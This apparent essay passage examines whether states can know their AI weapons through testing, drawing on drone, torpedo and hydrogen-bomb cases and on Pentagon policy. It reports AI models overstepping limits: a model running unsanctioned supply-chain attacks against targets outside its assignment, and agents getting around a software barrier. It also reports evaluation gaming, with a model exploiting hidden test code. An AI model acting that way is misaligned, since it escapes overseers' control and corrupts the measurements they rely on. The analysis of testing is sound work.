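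Behaviour can also change sharply from one model to the next. On September 28, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier that they trust. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, against targets outside its assignment and without being asked to, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous cyber activity, switched off, so the figures do not give the rate for the product that OpenAI sells.

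Suppose a ministry had tested Sol under those conditions, accepted a rate of about 6 in 100 and then replaced Sol with Astra. That rate would have been wrong for Astra by a factor of more than four, even though the test of Sol was correct.

It is harder to say what changed between the two models. If a run counts only when the attack is complete, the score can rise because the model tries more often, because it succeeds more often when it tries, or both. An owner would want to know which, because better instructions might reduce the model's propensity to attack but would do little about its capability.

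OpenAI, by contrast, says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings may be right, since the average rate across many situations can fall while the rate in one of them rises. But an owner who had seen only the average would have expected the rate to fall in AISI's test, where it rose. Nearly three weeks before AISI published, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

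### The same model with more to work with

A frontier model's results depend on its instructions, its tools and how much computing time it gets for each problem. Its owner can change any of these without changing the model. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on computing changes the capability that testers measure, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. In a separate study with the company Irregular, it concluded that evaluators need large budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to understand what recent models can do in cyber operations. A state that raises the token budget after the test may therefore have a stronger cyber tool than the one it tested, even though the model itself is unchanged.

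A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack, a commercial product's instructions and software nearly eliminated break-ins. Someone who later removed those instructions to suit a military task might therefore bring the break-ins back.

The old test still gives a minimum for capability. If the model once broke into a certain type of network, it can still do so with the same tools and effort, even if it has since been given more tools. But the test no longer gives a maximum, which is what a negotiator needs. For reliability and propensity, the old result may not even hold as a minimum, because longer instructions or an unfamiliar tool can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

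General models probably change in this way more often than in any other, since each new prompt a user writes is a small change. A simple drone hardly changes in this way, because it takes no prompts and has only the computing power of its onboard chip.

### An enemy who adapts

The hypothetical interceptors went from 90 hits to 45 when the enemy put heaters in its decoys, although their software had not changed. Any weapon can become less effective when conditions change, but a trained system is more vulnerable because it may rely on cues that its owner never listed. Davidovic and Regan point out that operators may also find it hard to tell when a system is outside the conditions it was trained for. They conclude that testing has to continue after fielding and that each new environment may require more tests, but acknowledge that it is often difficult to say what counts as a new environment.

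The old result is still valid for the enemy as it was during the test, and it may become useful again. If heaters turn out to be expensive and the enemy returns to cold decoys, the interceptors' earlier score of 90 applies again.

This kind of change happens in any war against a competent opponent, and it is the only kind the owner cannot refuse. It is also easy to overlook. Installing a new model leaves a new file and usually a record of who installed it, but the first sign that an enemy has changed its decoys may be a run of misses, which looks much like bad luck.

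### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that is party to the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The article does not specify how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

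The American rules on change are more detailed. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Legal reviewers must examine modifications as well as new purchases. After a weapon's first full operational test, any change must go through appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The services must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests, which in principle includes changes in an enemy's tactics.

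Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming drones. The invented interceptors might therefore be exempt too, although they would still need tests. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

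The directive does not define "substantially", and the word is difficult to apply to a trained model. With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the old code with the new and see that only the code for the fuel gauge has changed. Retraining typically changes almost all of a model's parameters slightly, and the size of those changes is a poor guide to how the model's behaviour has changed. The owner therefore has to test the updated model to find out whether it differs enough to need the full review. Every update needs a quick screening test, and those that look different need a longer one. Somebody has to decide beforehand how big a difference matters.

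The directive's more specific trigger for extra tests is a change in a weapon's "operating states", which for an interceptor might be searching, tracking and attacking. Testers must identify any new states, and new or revised states can require additional testing. This works well when an engineer adds a fourth state, such as "return to base", but it could miss a retrained seeker, which may have the same three states and choose different targets in each of them.

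The directive does not cover some of the systems in this section. It excludes cyber capabilities, such as an AI agent that breaks into networks, and anything that is not a weapon system, such as a general model that drafts plans. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. That is broadly right, since the directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust but leaves the methods to other offices.

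A revision of the directive is overdue. Its last update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised version seems to have become public by early December.

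### Thirty days to field a new model

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026) pushes for faster change. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is to arrange with AI companies to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, interprets this as an express directive. Hegseth also made it a primary criterion for buying models. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

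The memo calls for removing "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies" that inhibit rapid fielding. This could mean faster testing or less of it. The unclassified text does not mention Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, but there is no public sign that it has.

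Thirty days is also less drastic than it sounds, because testers can start before a model's public release, as AISI did with Astra, and because the models in question mostly advise people. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, a new model mainly changes the advice that staffs receive. But the same article describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. A new model would then also change what the system does before anyone intervenes.

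NSPM-11, issued five months after the memo, also calls for speed but with more assurance. It requires rigorous testing and orders agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That gives the government control over when its models change, although "materially" raises the same problem as "substantially".

The pressure for speed has continued. On September 28 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. It tells officials to reuse earlier test results and give interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, according to the official statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American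 Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The statement does not specify whether a new enemy decoy would be such a change. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

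The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. The command's approved mission includes building cheap unmanned systems "to operationalize adaptation" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Freezing the weapon and what it costs

An owner can prevent most of these changes by leaving continual learning off and not installing new models or adding new tools. The owner can lock the tested version and compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any parameter does, to check that every drone carries that version. If the owner does install an update, it can start with a tenth of the fleet, so that a fault does not reach every drone at once. It can also run regression tests, which repeat the old trials on the new version to see whether anything has got worse. These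 would have caught the interceptors' new trouble with fog if the old trials had included fog. Davidovic and Regan similarly recommend fielding weapons gradually, within clearly defined limits on where and how they operate.

So the second premise is too strong. AI weapons change after testing largely because their owners let them, and an owner who wants to know its weapons can freeze them instead. The exception is the enemy's adaptation, which the owner doesn't control and which puts a frozen weapon at a disadvantage. Hegseth's January memo calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", and Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can reprogram an AI weapon rapidly.

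An invented example shows roughly how large the loss is. Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every eight weeks, and each one cuts the interceptors' hits from 90 to 45 until they get an updated seeker. Engineers need one week to collect images and retrain the seeker, plus time to test it.

| Testing time per update | Weeks out of eight at 45 hits | Average hits per 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
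| None | 1 | 84 |
| 1 week | 2 | 79 |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 68 |
| 7 weeks | 8 | 45 |

If testing takes seven weeks, each update arrives just as the enemy changes its decoys again, so the owner does no better than if it never updated. Cutting testing to one week gains 34 hits per 100 attackers. Skipping testing entirely gains only five or six more.

Whether that last gain is worth having depends on how often updates are faulty. Suppose a faulty update leaves the interceptors hitting nothing until the next update arrives, and the one-week test catches every fault. When the test finds a fault, the owner keeps the old seeker until the next decoy appears. The two policies then bring down the same number of attackers on average if one update in nine is faulty. If faults are rarer, skipping the test brings down more.

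That calculation includes only missed attackers. A fault that sent the interceptors after friendly aircraft would do far more harm, and would justify the week of testing even if it were much rarer. The right amount of testing also depends on the weapon. A crew under drone attack every night may reasonably accept a lightly tested update. The owner of a system that warns of nuclear attack needs frequent updates less and has much more to fear from a false alarm, so it can test for months.

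## What testing can establish

The argument's third premise is that an owner cannot learn enough about an AI weapon by testing it. Militaries misjudged their weapons long before AI, and two American cases show how a test programme can fail. The Navy ran too few realistic trials of a torpedo, and the designers of a hydrogen bomb left a reaction out of their calculations.

### A torpedo and a bomb

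The US Navy entered the Second World War with a new submarine torpedo, the Mark 14. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where there was no armour. The Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. According to *H-008-3*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2017), each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and factories could not make enough of them. Testers instead used exercise torpedoes with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the target.

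The Navy had tried an earlier version of the magnetic exploder with live warheads in May 1926. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, it fired two torpedoes at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other blew the submarine in two. There were no more live tests of magnetic exploders before the war. One failure in two trials is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1 to 99 percent.

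On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. Other captains had similar results, and the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the Navy's weapons, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes into nets, which proved the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, a year's production.

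The pre-war tests had not revealed the depth error because the exercise head was lighter than the real warhead, and the instrument that recorded the torpedo's depth had the same error as the torpedo's depth control. More tests with that equipment would also have given wrong readings.

The Mark 14 torpedo's flaws also hid one another. Once crews corrected for depth, many more torpedoes exploded too early. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and Cox writes that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early. That June the fleet switched off the magnetic exploders, which left the simpler contact exploder, which fires when the torpedo strikes a hull. Defense Media Network recounts that in July the *Tinosa* fired eleven duds in nearly perfect conditions. The contact exploder had worked at 30 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.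 Square hits, the kind captains tried for, were the most likely to fail. The Navy did not have a reliable torpedo until early 1944.

A few live shots would have given a warning. If half of all torpedoes fail, ten shots have a better than 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Ten torpedoes would have cost about $1.6 million in today's money, compared with $128 million for the 800 that submarines fired before the net tests. Because the flaws masked one another, the Navy would have needed several rounds of tests, with repairs in between.

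In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States set off an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, or 6 megatons, but got 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7.

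The device used a new fuel, lithium deuteride, in which about 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that burns readily in a fusion explosion. In the usual account, the designers counted on this reaction but assumed that the rest of the lithium, the isotope lithium-7, would do nothing. However, a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing another neutron, so the device had far more usable fuel than they had calculated. This account is probably right in outline, though the National Security Archive notes that exactly how and why the scientists miscalculated is still classified.

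If the designers had run the same calculation a thousand times, they would have got about 6 megatons each time. Repeating a test reveals a fault only if the fault can occur in the test, and this also applies to simulated tests of AI weapons. If the programmers left smoke out of the simulation, an interceptor can shoot down a million simulated drones and its owner still will not know how its seeker behaves in smoke.

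### How many clean trials an owner needs

If the fault can occur in the test, an owner can use statistics to work out how many trials to run. Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, that chance is 37 percent, so a hundred trials without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

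A tester who wants to claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a weapon with failure rate p would rarely pass them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The tester rounds the answer up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
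|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3 divided by p trials without a failure. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100 or worse, a tester who runs 299 trials has at most a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures and wrongly approving the weapon.

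Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if the tester allows for one failure from the start. An owner who repairs the weapon after a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier trials were of a different version.

At $160,000 per torpedo shot, 299 trials would cost about $48 million and 2,995 would cost about $479 million. Software is much cheaper to test because an engineer can copy a drone's guidance model and run it through 3,000 simulated attacks overnight. This gives the owner of an AI weapon an advantage the Bureau of Ordnance lacked, although live trials still use up drones.

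Some failures have to be so rare that no practical number of trials can show they are rare enough. For a system that watches for nuclear attack all year round, three years without a false alarm support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that false alarms come less than once a year on average. To claim less than one a century with the same confidence, the owner would need 300 years without one. Engineers can replay old sensor recordings at high speed, but they have only a few decades of recordings, nearly all from peacetime.

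The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many weapons the owner uses. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 20 failures among 20,000 drones. A commander can accept 20 drones falling into the sea, but not 20 drones attacking friendly troops. The owner therefore needs to set the number of trials separately for each kind of failure, with the most trials for the most harmful kind.

### Why war is hard to sample

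The formula holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, so its guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift. An interceptor that has passed 2,995 trials without a failure may still fail half the time once the enemy uses a new kind of jammer, much as heated decoys halved the hits of the hypothetical interceptors.

Choosing test conditions at random wouldn't help much. If the jammer appeared on one test day in a thousand, 2,995 trials would include about three with jamming, and the owner would expect one or two failures. Running a separate set of trials with jamming is better, however rare jamming is in peacetime, because jamming may be the normal condition in war.

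Testing a weapon against an enemy's countermeasures requires knowing what to imitate. An enemy with a good jammer has a reason to keep it switched off until it matters, because every use gives the other side a chance to record the signal and prepare. The weapon's owner also has a reason to avoid realistic trials on an open range, where foreign satellites may see what the weapon can do. Engineers can build their own jammers and have colleagues attack the weapon in every way they can think of. This may cover most of the cheap attacks, but it leaves out any that nobody on the team thought of.

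Realistic trials are also dangerous. In September 1923 seven American destroyers ran aground at high speed during a night exercise, after which the US Navy severely cut back realistic night training. Japan kept training at night and accepted the risk. It also fired its torpedoes at real target ships, and Cox credits this testing with making the Type 93, Japan's long-range torpedo, much more reliable than its American counterparts. Several accidental explosions occurred during its development. The Japanese navy knew more about its torpedo partly because it was willing to spend money and accept accidents to gain that knowledge.

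A nuclear crisis is harder to simulate than a battle. An exercise can include real jamming and real explosions, but the officers taking part know that nobody is about to launch a nuclear missile. There have been only a handful of nuclear crises, all between governments that did not use modern AI. An AI system that advises leaders on an enemy's intentions therefore has few relevant cases to learn from or be tested on. A state can test the system in a thousand invented crises, but it has little basis for judging how closely the next real one will resemble them.

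### Failures at sea

Trials of uncrewed boats in 2025 showed how a system can fail when its parts have to work together outside the laboratory. Reuters reported in August that one autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In another test a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat pulling it and threw that boat's captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

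The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril, an American defence company, had failed in a Navy exercise off California that May. The boats rejected commands and went idle, as their fail-safe required, and drifted where they could endanger other vessels. Anduril said in its defence that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

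Anduril's point is fair but limited. An owner learns from a failed trial, and the Bureau of Ordnance would have benefited from a few failed trials in the 1930s. The idle boats also show why an owner should test fail-safes too. Stopping is a sensible response to a fault in one boat on an empty sea, but it creates a new danger when a dozen boats stop at once near other ships or under enemy fire.

These few incidents do not establish a failure rate for autonomous boats in general. Journalists are more likely to hear about collisions than about uneventful trials, and the number of uneventful trials is not public.

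### Testing an AI that attacks networks

Frontier models are harder to test than boats because they can do so many different things. AISI has built one of the more demanding public tests, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

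The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. In the standard exact method, the lower limit is the rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare.

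| Version | Attempts completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap between 26 and 65 percent, but overlap alone does not prove that the versions are equally good. If they were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement from 30 to 60 percent, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that would be expensive, though probably not for a government deciding whether to rely on the model.

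Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The required improvement is also small, since by the earlier calculation for a 32-step task, the success rate on each step would only have to rise from about 96.3 to 98.4 percent.

Even a thousand attempts would not show how the model performs against a well-defended network. AISI says its range had no active defenders and lacked many of the security tools that real companies use. The model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. A state that wanted to use such a model against an enemy's air-defence network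 would most want to know how it performs against strong defences.

### When the model cheats

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 50 percent of the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates a model's time horizon from how often it succeeds at tasks of different lengths.

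In June 2026 METR tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable answer. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

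The result depends on how METR counts those attempts, as METR (2026) shows.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is nearly 900 times its lower end.

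The right way to score cheating depends on what the owner wants to know. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for someone who wants a program written within the rules. But a model that finds hidden source code has shown some ability to get at information that others tried to hide, which is useful in a cyber weapon. An intelligence agency that counted every such attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability to break into systems, while counting them all as successes would overestimate its ability to program. The agency should score the two abilities separately and record how often the model breaks rules when it could have succeeded within them.

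METR still reached a useful judgement from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It believed that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

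### A minimum, never a maximum

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Elicitation means trying to bring out that ability, for example with better prompts, more tools, further training or more computing time. Even after thorough elicitation, someone else may later find a better method, so a test result shows only the minimum a model can do.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates a network connected to operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The first version failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial controls. With help past that part, it might have completed the rest. A newer version completed the whole range a few weeks later.

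Computing limits can hide abilities in the same way. On a separate set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. With that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI reports that when it removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the limit. When a model solves every task, testers can't tell how much harder a task it could do.

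The trial formula can also put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but only for one exact set-up. If a model fails all ten trials, the owner can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below about 26 percent with the same tools, instructions and token budget. That limit does not apply to another team with a better prompt. A military can get a better estimate of what the model can do by giving it to several independent teams and increasing the token budget until results stop improving. Mythos Preview's results on "The Last Ones" were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI tried.

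OpenAI faced this problem when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its own safety framework. In other words, it did not have enough evidence to place Astra below that level. On September 1 it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, without saying how far, if at all, the model exceeded the threshold.

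If a company cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it can take the same precautions as if the model had it, and if the model doesn't, the main harm is some delay. A general who hopes to use that ability in an attack should assume the model lacks it and count only on what the model has already done. The same test results can therefore justify both strict safeguards and a cautious war plan, even though the safeguards assume a more capable model than the war plan does.

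### Bounds without an exact figure

Owners often don't need an exact figure, which is a reason for optimism about testing. Testers can run most trials in simulation and use expensive live shots to check the simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that 90 percent of interceptors will hit, and 27 of 30 hit in live trials. The match is encouraging, but the live result is compatible with a true hit rate of about 73 to 98 percent. Engineers can learn more from the same 30 shots by measuring how far each interceptor passes from the centre of its target. If the simulation predicts a typical distance of one metre and the real distance is three, the simulation is missing something, even if most shots still count as hits.

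Physical limits are firmer, because they hold whatever the software does. An electric drone can stay in the air for as long as its battery lasts, so

maximum distance = (battery energy ÷ power used) × speed

Suppose a drone has a 500 watt-hour battery and normally uses 1,000 watts to fly at 144 kilometres per hour. It can fly for half an hour and cover 72 kilometres. But its AI may fly in a way the designers did not expect, so it could go farther. If the drone needs only 600 watts at 100 kilometres per hour, it can stay up for 50 minutes and cover 83 kilometres, and a tailwind of 36 kilometres per hour would carry it another 30 kilometres. The owner can set a safe upper limit without understanding the drone's guidance model, by calculating the range for the most efficient way of flying, adding the effect of the strongest likely wind and rounding up. If that gives 150 kilometres, the owner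 can be confident that a town 200 kilometres away is out of reach.

Payload sets a similar limit. A drone carrying two kilograms of explosive cannot produce a bigger blast than two kilograms will give, and a hundred such drones carry only 200 kilograms. The damage still depends on what they hit, because a small charge can start a large fire at a fuel depot.

Owners can also restrict where and for how long a weapon operates. A software boundary may fail if an enemy jams the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. A separate timer that cuts the motor after ten minutes does not need those signals. With the same tailwind, the drone in the example could cover at most 30 kilometres in that time. Engineers can read the timer's circuit diagram and run the timer thousands of times on a bench without losing a drone.

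A safeguard of this kind can make a weapon safer even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. The Mark 14 torpedo sometimes circled back towards the submarine that had fired it, and Cox writes that the Navy never fully fixed this. In October 1944 a newer torpedo, the Mark 18, circled back and sank the American submarine *Tang*. A simple device that disarmed a torpedo after it turned too far could have protected the crew, whatever caused the turn.

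Two independent safeguards also reduce the number of trials an owner needs. Suppose a drone can attack outside its permitted area only if the software boundary and the timer both fail. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that this happens less than once in 10,000 flights, the owner needs 29,956 trials without a failure. If the safeguards fail independently, the owner need only show that each fails less than once in 100 times, because 1/100 × 1/100 is 1/10,000. That takes 368 trials of each without a failure, or 736 in total, for the same confidence in the two claims together. But if both safeguards depend on the same clock, one fault can disable both, and the calculation no longer holds. The Mark 14's depth control and the instrument that checked it shared such a fault.

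Castle Bravo shows the value of a safety margin, though it is often told as a story of complete ignorance. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a US defence agency report, write that its 15-megaton yield was "not a total surprise". The test's scientific staff had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield as well as a most probable one, and the designers sent both on February 18, less than two weeks before the explosion. The organisers' policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

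According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, the designers expected between 4 and 8 megatons, which would make the explosion almost twice their maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet have better evidence because they cite messages from the time. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the device, so his general defence of the test should be treated with some caution, but the messages are no less relevant.

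The margin protected the aircrews from the blast but not the people of nearby islands from radioactive fallout. About 665 islanders received excessive doses. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of similar size. Bravo also exploded over a coral reef, and the larger particles of pulverised reef soon fell back to earth. The organisers had a sound upper limit on the explosion, but they also needed one on the contamination.

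An owner of AI weapons can make the same mistake by limiting the wrong thing. Battery size limits how far a drone can fly, but a drone well within that range may still hit a neutral country's ship. The owner could reduce that risk by keeping the drones away from shipping lanes, which does not require predicting each decision they make.

A general model on a computer network has no such physical limits, but its owner can cap its computing time and physically disconnect its computers from the outside world. Disconnection is more dependable than a software barrier like the one OpenAI's agents got around before the Hugging Face attack. But a state has to connect the model to use it against an enemy's network, which removes the most dependable limit.

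## Who inside a state knows

"The state knows" can refer to the knowledge of the company that built the weapon, the office that tested it, the commander who uses it, or the head of government who decides whether to rely on it. Any of them can be unaware of something that another knows well. The argument so far has ignored these differences by treating the weapon's owner as one person.

After engineers retrained the invented interceptors' seekers to go by shape, several people together know the weapon rather well, but none of them knows all of it. The developer may know that the new version struggles in fog, because its engineers saw errors rise on blurred images. The test office knows that the interceptors hit 85 attackers in 100 on the clear days when it flew them. A commander on a foggy coast has seen four in ten miss, but blames a new decoy. The head of government has read that the country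 has an interceptor that works.

An AI weapon's developers know how they trained it and which versions failed. Commanders know how well it is working in their area against the current enemy, but often not why. Captains using the Mark 14 torpedo, for example, knew for months about failures that the Bureau of Ordnance blamed on them. Leaders learn nearly everything about the weapon second-hand, but they start wars and sign treaties, so the argument's two conclusions depend mostly on what leaders know.

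### How a test result gets lost

A test result passes through several people on its way from developer to leader, and most of them shorten it. Suppose four people pass on the interceptor's results in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping the warning about fog. The chance that the warning reaches the leader is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With three people, it is 51 percent. If all four keep the warning 95 percent of the time, it is 81 percent. Real hand-offs are not independent, since a warning in the first line of a report will probably get through all of them, while one in an appendix may be dropped at the first.

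Some results never leave the company that develops the weapon, which may regard its training data and failed tests as trade secrets and hand over only what the contract requires. Air Force officials had difficulty getting timely access to data even on an ordinary aircraft, the new T-7A training jet, and cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

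Classification keeps results from people inside the government who could use them. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out the classified ones. Anyone who relied on the inventory would have missed some of the most sensitive systems.

Optimism is harder to document, because few people admit to it. The best recent evidence concerns large federal computer projects, not weapons. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* reports that GAO compared its own risk assessments of 53 projects with the agencies' official ratings. The two matched for 27 projects, while GAO saw more risk than the agency in 24 and less in two. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance that at least 24 of the 26 mismatched ratings would be optimistic is about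 1 in 190,000. Wishful thinking is one possible cause, but outdated information is another, since agencies had failed to update 21 of the ratings on time. The Pentagon disagreed with GAO's recommendation and defended its own rating process.

Officials also have limited attention for reports. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026), and the department now uses AI to help write them. AI could give staff more time for checking. But a model can drop a caveat from a summary, as a tired official can, and someone has to compare the summary with the original to notice.

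### Ten projects and three officials

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) examined how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including systems that identify targets automatically.

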